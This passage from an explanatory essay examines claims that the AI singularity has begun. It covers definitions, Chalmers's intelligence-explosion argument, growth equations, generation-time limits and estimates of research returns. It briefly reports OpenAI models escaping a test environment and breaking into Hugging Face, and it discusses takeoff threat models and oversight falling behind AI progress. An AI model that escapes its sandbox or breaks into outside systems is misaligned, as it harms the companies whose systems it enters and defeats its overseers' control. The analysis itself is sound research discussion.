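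Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who is often cited on the opposite side, was dismissing a different claim. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huang replied that there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending in 2030, in an interview quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reports that he considered such predictions irresponsible and unscientific.

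Someone could agree with Huang about extinction and still expect a singularity, as Altman does. Huang had said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively been achieved, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. He holds that machines have reached roughly human ability and that companies can manage them safely, which leaves open whether progress will now accelerate.

### One test, two verdicts

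After Altman's podcast, *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) compared the views of two South African experts, Sidley and Rosman. Both took self-improvement as the test, but Sidley thought the singularity had begun and Rosman thought it had not.

Shivam writes that a system either is improving itself in this way or isn't. The disagreement is easier to understand if self-improvement comes in degrees, as it does in the existing systems that the mathematician Klainerman cites. AlphaZero became better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but people had fixed its design. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own coding software and tests each change on programming problems, and some changes make it better at producing further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes improvements to algorithms, including some that engineers use to train its own underlying language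 model. Anyone who counts these as self-improvement can say the process has begun.

Klainerman himself concludes that the singularity hasn't begun, because none of these systems keeps up a general acceleration without people. He compares the situation with attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals. Researchers have made substantial progress on individual cell components, but reactions that work in isolation can fail when other compounds are present, and nobody has got the parts to sustain one another. The comparison shows why progress on parts is weak evidence for the whole, though the whole may still be achievable. AI also has an advantage that early chemistry lacked, since engineers can supply the missing parts while they work on automating them.

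Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, two researchers at the University of Sydney, judge the declarations by two conditions they take from Vinge's 1993 essay: continuing, independent self-improvement and intelligence clearly above the human level. In Srugim's *מאסק ואלטמן* they point out that today's models do not learn while they are in use. A model that broke into outside systems during a test was unchanged afterwards. Shivam reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point to Business Insider and saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. But in Good's loop each machine designs a better successor, so a model that never changes could still take part. The crucial fact is therefore how much of that design work AI does.

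A month before the podcast, Altman had said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The AI researcher Stuart Russell inferred from this that Altman did not really believe the threshold had been met. Anthropic says that Claude writes most of its code, but it also reports large gaps in its models' judgement about which goals to pursue.

Others applied criteria that have little to do with self-improvement. Shortly before the podcast, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, took this as evidence that Altman was right, because AI had "slipped from our control". Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that it showed only that the companies had isolated the test badly. Brian Jackson,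 an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said a genuine singularity would involve AI setting its own goals, which had not happened.

Losing control of a system is different from being overtaken by it, since even a fairly simple computer virus can escape its maker's control. An intelligence explosion also does not require machines that choose their own goals, since even a docile machine of the kind Good hoped for could start one.

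### One sentence, three claims

"We're now, like, in the singularity" says very different things under the definitions of Yudkowsky's three schools.

Under the accelerating-change definition, "the singularity has begun" means that technology is advancing faster than it used to and that its advances help produce further ones. Most people could accept this, including many who dislike the word. Crowcroft observes that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. But if progress is exponential, the claim was equally true in 1990. Kurzweil's "knee" has the same problem, because an exponential curve looks steep ahead from every point on it. For that reason, the neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science, feeling that we are at a critical point is poor evidence that we are. Altman makes the same observation about the curve, but uses it to reassure readers that living through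 the change will feel manageable.

If the singularity means an intelligence explosion, the sentence means that AI is already speeding up AI research so much that years of advances take months. This is a much stronger claim. As a rough scale, Altman's essay imagines doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, which means working 10 or 120 times as fast. The scientists he mentions reported a factor of two or three. If that applied to every part of AI research, a decade's work would still take between three and five years. That would be a remarkable gain but far short of what he imagines, as he concedes by using the word "larval".

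If the singularity is a prediction horizon, saying it has begun means that minds beyond human understanding now shape events, so nobody can foresee what comes next. Altman can hardly mean this, because he makes predictions in his essay. He expects robots that do physical tasks in 2027, and says that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He also says the singularity will be hugely positive, which nobody could foresee under this definition.

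So the first claim is plausible but has little bearing on the present, his evidence is far from enough to establish the second, and his own forecasts contradict the third.

### Is the word too vague to keep?

Because the term has so many meanings, a speaker can offer evidence for a mild claim while listeners hear a dramatic one. If the dramatic claim fails, the speaker can say they meant only the mild one. Crowcroft accuses the industry of deliberately confusing the singularity with AGI and with uploading human minds into computers. The confusion is real, though it is hard to know whether anyone causes it on purpose. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the idea that AI had passed the singularity "laughable", partly because the word usually means a step beyond AGI. He doubted that even AGI had arrived, and pointed to ten tasks he had drawn up with the AI researcher Miles Brundage on which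 a machine would have to match the best human experts. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

A speaker can fix a vague term by defining it. People also disagree about what "AGI" means, but forecasters still produce usable estimates when they specify what would count as AGI. Much the same is true of the singularity, except for versions such as infinite progress that nothing could ever confirm.

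People who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what humans want, no longer use the word "singularity" much, according to AISafety.info. Many AI safety researchers prefer terms for particular scenarios. In a "hard takeoff", the transition to superintelligence is sudden, and in a "soft" one it is gradual. "FOOM", possibly named after the sound of something swelling enormously in an instant, is roughly a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated it at length. Both eventually expected very fast change, but they disagreed about whether it would come abruptly from self-improvement in one place, as Yudkowsky argued, or gradually and from many places. A "sharp left turn", a term coined by the researcher Nate Soares, is an event in which a system's abilities quickly extend to many new fields but its alignment does not. It could happen without recursive self-improvement.

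These terms separate questions that "singularity" combines, such as how fast change will be, where it will start and whether safety measures will keep working. But AISafety.info warns that their meanings overlap and have shifted, and even Christiano's "slow takeoff" ends up very fast. Altman's announcement that "the takeoff has started" uses the newer vocabulary and is no clearer for it. Researchers who gave up the word have not necessarily given up the idea behind it, and Christiano still thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely".

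### The comparison with religion

Critics also hear religious expectation in talk of the singularity, in which a great event is near and will bring either paradise or the end of the world, and in some versions believers will live for ever. Klainerman writes that people in the industry treat superintelligence both as a Holy Grail and as a doomsday scenario. He compares the idea that consciousness will "emerge" from complex machines with an appeal to the hand of God, because it names a mystery without explaining it. Crowcroft dismisses uploading minds to achieve immortality as "total gibberish right now". People who talk about the singularity can encourage the religious comparison themselves. Altman said he had been waiting for this moment his whole life, and on the same podcast he warned against letting one model become "the machine god".

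The resemblance may help explain why the idea attracts people, and it is a good reason to check whether they believe it because of hope or fear rather than evidence. But it isn't evidence about whether machines will speed up AI research. Good's hopes and fears were just as extreme, but he argued from premises about machine design that others can examine and dispute. The comparison is a stronger objection to promises of immortality than to his argument that machines could design better machines.

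Klainerman's main objection doesn't rely on it either. He asks how a process that optimises for a goal set by people could invent new concepts, as physicists did in moving from Newton's mechanics to general relativity, and he thinks those who predict an explosion should answer this. Some of his other doubts rest on his philosophical convictions, including that reality extends beyond the physical world, but readers can ask the question about new concepts without sharing those convictions.

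### Who gains from saying so

Most people who have declared a singularity sell AI or run companies that build it. Crowcroft told Live Science that Musk, like people at OpenAI and Anthropic, was "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have argued that the idea of conscious machines is a tactic for promoting commercial products. Riemer and Peter warn in Srugim that talk of a "rogue agent" shifts responsibility for poor engineering and management from the company to the technology.

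The tone can also benefit a company. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman uses his essay to try to convince readers that everything will be fine, when Mowshowitz thinks that by default it won't be. Warnings attract similar suspicion. According to Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian agreed with the main point of Wang's post but noticed that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or stop. Fithian wanted democratic governments to set the agenda and the public to stop taking its cues from the industry.

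A speaker's interest doesn't make a claim false, and people on both sides of this debate have interests. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes Huang making that accusation against AI leaders who warn of disaster. Huang's company is the leading supplier of AI processors, and he argues against new regulation and against slowing down. If motive were enough to refute a claim, it would refute his too. Some statements also go against the speaker's interest. In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers, many of them at the leading AI companies, asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, which would be an odd request if they were trying to sell more AI. A cynic could reply that warnings advertise the product's power, but if praise and warnings both count as advertising, calling a claim advertising doesn't help us judge whether it is true.

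A speaker's interest should affect how much weight readers give unsupported testimony. Altman's report of what scientists told him deserves caution because readers can't see who the scientists were or how they measured their productivity. Mathematical results are easier to judge. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable 5 helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. Shivam reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called it "a big day" after the proof passed checking. Anthropic stood to gain from the result, but anyone with the training could test it without trusting the company.

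## How would an intelligence explosion work?

Philosophers and economists have written out the premises and equations of the argument for an intelligence explosion, so people can judge it without having to trust an AI company. How far Good's loop speeds up progress depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the ability to make the next one and on how long a round takes, both of which he left open.

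### Good's argument in numbered steps

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

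1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which he considers cautious. He also adds "absent defeaters" to every step. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine. Someone who expects governments to ban the research can still accept the argument.

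The timing matters even on this long timescale. Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually make people vastly more intelligent anyway. Chalmers noted in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, that IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. At that rate, scores would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but would fall far short of the gap between a human and a mouse.

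Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom weakened the second argument by pointing out that intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck, and that any beings who ask how likely it was to evolve must live where that luck occurred. Chalmers accepted that this raised doubts and decided to rely mainly on brain simulation.

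Premise 2 holds if people build AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Simulating a brain might not qualify, because a more accurate copy of a brain would be no more intelligent than the original. A learning algorithm probably would qualify, because engineers can improve the algorithm or extend the training. AI companies now use machine learning, which makes this premise easier to accept than it was in 2010. It would still fail if human intelligence were at or near a limit.

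### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers gets from AI+ to AI++ by repeating Good's step. He uses "AI₁" for the first machine that is more intelligent than its maker. If AI₁ can build an AI₂ that is more intelligent by at least the same margin, and AI₂ can build an AI₃ in the same way, and so on, enough steps lead to superintelligence.

The most crucial assumption in the argument for an intelligence explosion, according to Chalmers, is what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, machines pass 100 times the starting level in 49 generations. In one of Chalmers's examples of how the thesis might fail, a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent,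 and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21 per cent, however many generations followed. The thesis would also fail if more intelligent systems were no better at design.

Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold only for one class of systems, and only for enough steps, say a hundred, to reach superintelligence. This limited thesis is easier to defend, but someone still has to show that such a class exists.

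The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains would approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each new system as better by at least a fixed margin, so the gains in his argument can't shrink towards nothing. This makes the argument logically sound, but it still depends on each machine being able to build a successor that much better, which Chalmers acknowledged was open to question. He was disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument might largely depend on it.

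A teacher in one of his audiences tested the reasoning by imagining a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and human brains limit how much anyone can learn. Designers of AI may avoid the limits of the brain, since they can change the machine that does the learning, but an AI that is 10 per cent better at designing AI may still not produce a successor that is 10 per cent better.

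There is little direct evidence about the intelligence explosion thesis. The forum post *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* frames the issue as whether the gains from reinvesting in cognition would shrink away or grow explosively. It suggests that the growth of hominid brains over evolutionary time is evidence of increasing returns to brain size, presumably because the brain's wiring improved. But those returns were in survival and reproduction, and they may not tell us much about returns in the ability to design minds.

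Von Neumann had already considered such a threshold in the late 1940s. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his view that there is a "critical size" for machines that build other machines. Machines below it build only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build more complex ones, and the process "can become explosive". He never defined the threshold precisely. Zhang and colleagues think current AI is still below a similar one, partly because most attempts at autonomous self-improvement level off quickly. In one method, a language model criticises and revises its own answers, but the improvement stops after a few rounds. This is only weak evidence against premise 3, because revising a fixed model's answers offers much less room for improvement than designing a new model.

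### Does intelligence have one scale, and does it have a ceiling?

Chalmers's argument compares machines by their intelligence, as if intelligence were a single quantity. *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats the choice of a quantity as the first part of any singularity hypothesis, and uses the general intelligence of artificial agents. Many researchers doubt that any single quantity should be called intelligence, or that a measure that works for people would work for machines.

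Chalmers argues that the case for an intelligence explosion doesn't require a general notion of intelligence. It needs only an ability, G, that helps a system create others with more of G, and another ability, H, that rises with it. For example, G might be programming skill and H a particular kind of reasoning. If G explodes, so does H. But the link between them has to be established case by case, and Chalmers finds it more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. An explosion in programming skill might therefore leave some valued abilities unchanged.

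The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that any measure people devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously.

A more technical problem is that the same progress can look different on different scales. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit our ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly linearly while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, because the rating is a logarithm of those odds.

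This choice has less effect on whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date. If a quantity grows beyond every limit by some date, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale do make a difference. If engineers measure a system by the average time between its mistakes, that figure becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, while its accuracy only reaches 100 per cent. Ord applies this to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take to do it, that a system completes at a stated success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be unable to do many other things.

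Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics limit intelligence, but he thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had brought humans close to that limit. He argues that even if no algorithm were much better than the brain's, speed and numbers could still make a vast difference. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, did in five years. This supports the claim that machines could go far beyond people, but not that they would get there by a loop that keeps accelerating.

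### The growth equation

Recent models of that loop borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress:

dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a given amount of computing power can do. L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, because researchers duplicate and hinder one another's work.

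The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, the growth rate halves with each doubling, so progress is much slower than exponential.

Once AI does all the research, labour depends on A. It equals the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by what the software gets out of it, so L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives:

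dA/dt = k · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = k · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If software improves much faster than the supply of computing power grows, C is roughly constant. It can then be combined with k into a single constant, c:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of c · A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^λ, because the research labour has doubled, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas have become harder to find. The returns ratio, r = λ/β, shows which effect is stronger.

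If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each month. If r is 1, the percentage stays the same and growth is exponential. This is close to what the proportionality thesis describes when every generation takes equally long, so the thesis alone doesn't imply a singularity. If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Growth is then hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity at time 1/((λ−β) · c · A₀^(λ−β)), where A₀ is its starting level.

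Ord's paper uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, but here r means the returns ratio, λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ otherwise. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the returns ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

Researchers use the equation because it might describe much of the rise before something else intervenes. Ord points out that a model in which software only gets more work out of the same computers describes a "labour explosion". A is therefore not quite the same as intelligence, and the model leaves out the possibility that real systems could also use their labour to become more intelligent.

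### A worked example

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through the equation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, central estimates from a working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. These values give a returns ratio of 1.386. Li, Gao and colleagues assume that A starts out growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant.

Because the rate rises from the beginning, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months. Each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and the equation's solution becomes infinite after about 16.7 months.

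| Doubling | Level of A | Length of this doubling (months) | Time since the start (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 2nd | 4 | 3.01 | 6.95 |
| 3rd | 8 | 2.30 | 9.25 |
| 4th | 16 | 1.75 | 11.00 |
| 5th | 32 | 1.34 | 12.34 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 0.35 | 15.53 |
| 20th | about 1 million | 0.02 | 16.57 |

Li and colleagues say that such numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The result also depends on what "doubling time" means. If it means that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 19.0 months.

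The date also depends on the gap between λ and β, so modest errors in either have a large effect. The blow-up would come after about 34 months if λ were 1.30 and β were 1.11, but after about 11 months if λ were 1.50 and β were 0.91.

The value of λ is also unusual, because in Jones's model, as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the research labour makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, so extra researchers help one another more than they get in the way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no blow-up. The example shows what follows from an r of 1.386, but whether r is that high has to be measured.

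### Faster than exponential, but no singularity

In the growth equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this results from writing the equation as a power of A, and isn't true of feedback loops in general.

One exception is the formula Kurzweil preferred, in which growth depends on A × log A. Successive doublings take times roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of these has no limit. The formula is rather special, though, and Ord would consider it minor if it were the only exception.

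His more important point is that AI improves in steps. Developers train a system, use it to help build the next one, and repeat. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. The equation above has no generation time because it assumes that every tiny improvement immediately contributes to the next. That assumption is harmless when the steps are very short. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. A smooth curve describes that well enough, but steps in AI research can take months.

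If every round takes the same time, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite at every date, however large the gains become. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length above zero.

Ord proves that a singularity requires two conditions. The generation times must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and the gains must add up to an infinite one. Larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. In one of his examples, the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the loop never reaches a singularity even though each round multiplies A by 2^A. In another, the loop does reach one, although the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A.

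The word "singularity" may tell us little about how fast these loops produce change. If A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year, A has more than 600 digits after just over two years in the loop without a singularity. In the loop with one, A has risen by only about 70 after fifty years, and the singularity comes after about a hundred. Someone worried about rapid change should be much more worried about the loop without a singularity.

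Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. If each round takes six months but brings a larger percentage gain than the last, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at six months. When the doubling time is shrinking, growth is faster than exponential, but it is not necessarily heading for a singularity.

### Solomonoff's halving series, with and without a floor

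The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a simple model of shrinking generation times in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the work of designing them. After the first doubling, the AI systems think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months. In the model, speed becomes infinite after 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

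Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. If both happened together, each generation would be more intelligent than the last and would build its successor more quickly.

Now suppose that everything else stays the same, but no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips.

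| Generation | Speed | Finished after, with no floor | Finished after, with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 years | 4 years |
| 6 | 64 | 3.94 years | 4.25 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 years | 5.25 years |
| 20 | about 1 million | two minutes before 4 years | 7.75 years |

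The two versions are identical for the first 3.75 years, so nobody could tell them apart from the early record. After that, the version with a floor settles into exponential growth, with speed rising sixteenfold every year but never becoming infinite. Still, a step that used to take two years now takes three months, which is fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion if the term means years of advances compressed into months.

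The roboticist Hans Moravec found that Solomonoff's result doesn't require speed to double with each generation of machines. It also holds if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes two years, the later ones take 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of that, and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total has no limit. Moravec's exact threshold is only slightly above this linear case. Any minimum generation time rules out a singularity in all of these versions.

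Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some feedback loops in AI are short. A system might take only seconds to rewrite the software that organises a language model's work and gives it tools, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better training method takes months, and developing new chipmaking equipment can take decades. AI could greatly shorten these times without bringing any of them close to zero.

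If each round multiplies A by a constant factor, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. It becomes faster than exponential as AI shortens the generation time, then exponential again, at a much higher rate, once the generation time reaches its minimum. Finally, growth levels off as A approaches a ceiling. Since the pace depends so much on the generation time, he suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report theirs.

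He stresses that none of this makes AI research safe. A tenfold speedup in research alone could be dangerous, and it does not require r to be above 1 or the curve to change shape.

### Delays and diverted effort

Li and colleagues reach a similar result about delay. They keep the growth equation but assume that an improvement adds to the research labour only after a fixed time, because companies must first train and deploy the improved system. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the blow-up. If the delay is three months, for example, the AI labour used in any three-month period comes from improvements made before that period began. That labour is finite, so the progress it can make in the period is finite too.

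Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If A had already doubled 20 times, it would double roughly 20 more times in the next 6.4 months and 40 times in the 6.4 months after that. The result would not apply if some improvements sped up research immediately, because it depends on all the feedback being delayed.

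They also consider diverting some of the AI labour to other work, such as safety research. Diverting a fixed share only postpones the blow-up. In their example, diverting half the labour delays it from 16.7 months to about 44. To turn the blow-up into exponential growth, the share has to increase as A rises, reaching 47 per cent when A is ten times its starting level and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times. Even that might not be enough for safety. In another of their examples, nearly all the labour eventually goes to overseeing AI, but oversight still falls further behind, because ideas for improving oversight become harder to find more quickly than ideas for improving AI.

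### Why the date stays uncertain

The growth equation gives one exact date for the blow-up. Li and colleagues replace its smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, but more often as A rises. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor. In this model, chance affects when the blow-up happens, but whether it happens still depends only on whether r is above 1.

The larger each improvement is, the less certain the date of the blow-up. If each one adds 1 per cent to A, hundreds of small delays and early discoveries average out, and the 90 per cent range for the blow-up is 15.5 to 17.9 months. If each one doubles A, a single slow discovery can delay the whole process, and the range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months.

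As the blow-up approaches, the forecast range gets shorter in months, but not relative to the time left. This is because after each improvement the process looks just as it did at the start, only faster. If each improvement doubles A, the average time left is always about 4.2 times the expected wait for the next one, and nine times out of ten the actual time left is between 2.1 and 7.1 times that wait. When the next doubling is a month away on average, that range is about two to seven months.

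Suppose a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time. In this model, it must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The example begins at 4.5 months, which is already too late for a 95 per cent chance.

These ranges assume that λ and β are known exactly, but r is uncertain. Li and colleagues cite one estimate that puts it between about 0.7 and 2.1. If r is only just above 1, the blow-up could be extremely distant. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions, this possibility makes the average waiting time infinite even if we know that r exceeds 1. An average date for the singularity can therefore be meaningless even when a median is informative. With one illustrative spread of values for r, and given that r exceeds 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it exceeds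 five years.

### How soon could anyone tell?

Li and colleagues also calculate how many improvements an observer must see before distinguishing an accelerating process from steady exponential growth. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the starting rate, and knows exactly how fast the improvements would speed up if the process were accelerating. The observer decides once and accepts a 5 per cent chance of mistaking either process for the other.

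| Each improvement adds | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision (months) | Average time then left before blow-up (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100 per cent (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900 per cent (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Small improvements are easier to learn from, because many of them arrive before A has changed much. If progress comes in a few large jumps, an observer gets proof of acceleration with little time left to act on it, about nine days if the jumps are tenfold.

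Real observers see papers, experiments and new models rather than a complete list of improvements, and they don't know the starting rate of improvement or how fast it would increase. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of observations can rule it out.

Even if we knew that growth was accelerating, we wouldn't know where it would lead. Ord imagines a measure of AI that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. That is faster than exponential growth, but if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would still be finite at every date. Many people would nevertheless take those first three months for the start of a singularity.

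## Would diminishing returns or bottlenecks stop it?

Diminishing returns would stop an intelligence explosion if the returns ratio, r, were below 1, and bottlenecks could stop one even if r were above 1. The best-known estimates for AI software put r between about 1.2 and 1.9, but they are based on little data, and a simple adjustment for scarce computing power lowers all of them to below 1.

### How researchers estimate r

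Nobody has yet seen AI do all AI research, so researchers estimate r from the record of human research. In the growth equation, software improves at a steady percentage rate when extra research input exactly makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Software is more efficient when it needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability.

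If the number of researchers doubles every year and efficiency doubles every eight months, efficiency doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of researchers. So r is 1.5, which is high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this ratio in a 2025 report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Later work, such as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), builds its measures in the same way. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Eth and Davidson also found that the feedback from past software progress was too weak to accelerate it without more researchers. An explosion would therefore need the extra feedback from AI doing the research.

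### What the estimates rest on

The range of 1.2 to 1.9 comes from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research institute Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error). They measured research input by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, and compared the growth in papers with existing estimates of how fast each field's software had improved.

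All three central estimates are above 1, and the one for language models is the highest. Its 90 per cent credible interval runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, meaning there is a 90 per cent chance that the true value is in that range if the model is right. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in those fields.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. It misses much of the work of people who train models at companies, as well as ideas that cross from one field to another. For instance, language models use "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision. The measure of output is no better, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume that it was constant.

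They also tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. On their figures, each year OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency roughly tripled. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight because that was roughly its share of research spending. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This measure has the opposite flaw, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

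*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brought these numbers to wider attention. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper takes its range for r from Ho and Whitfill, so it doesn't independently confirm that range. It adds an estimate that if r stayed at these levels after AI had taken over all the research, and no other bottleneck emerged, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

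The calculation, in the paper's supplement, averages the results for the three fields to get the values of λ and β in Li and colleagues' worked example. It assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months.

The same equation reaches infinity after about 19 months, only two months later. By the time progress is ten times as fast, software would be about 370 times as efficient as at the start. The forecast therefore depends on r staying high across a range nobody has observed, even close to the point where the equation must fail. Chan and colleagues accept that r will eventually drop below 1 and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

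They list reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Past estimates come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the gains counted as software progress may have depended on bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs and relatively little in small ones. If so, r would be lower than estimated when computing power is held fixed. But most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

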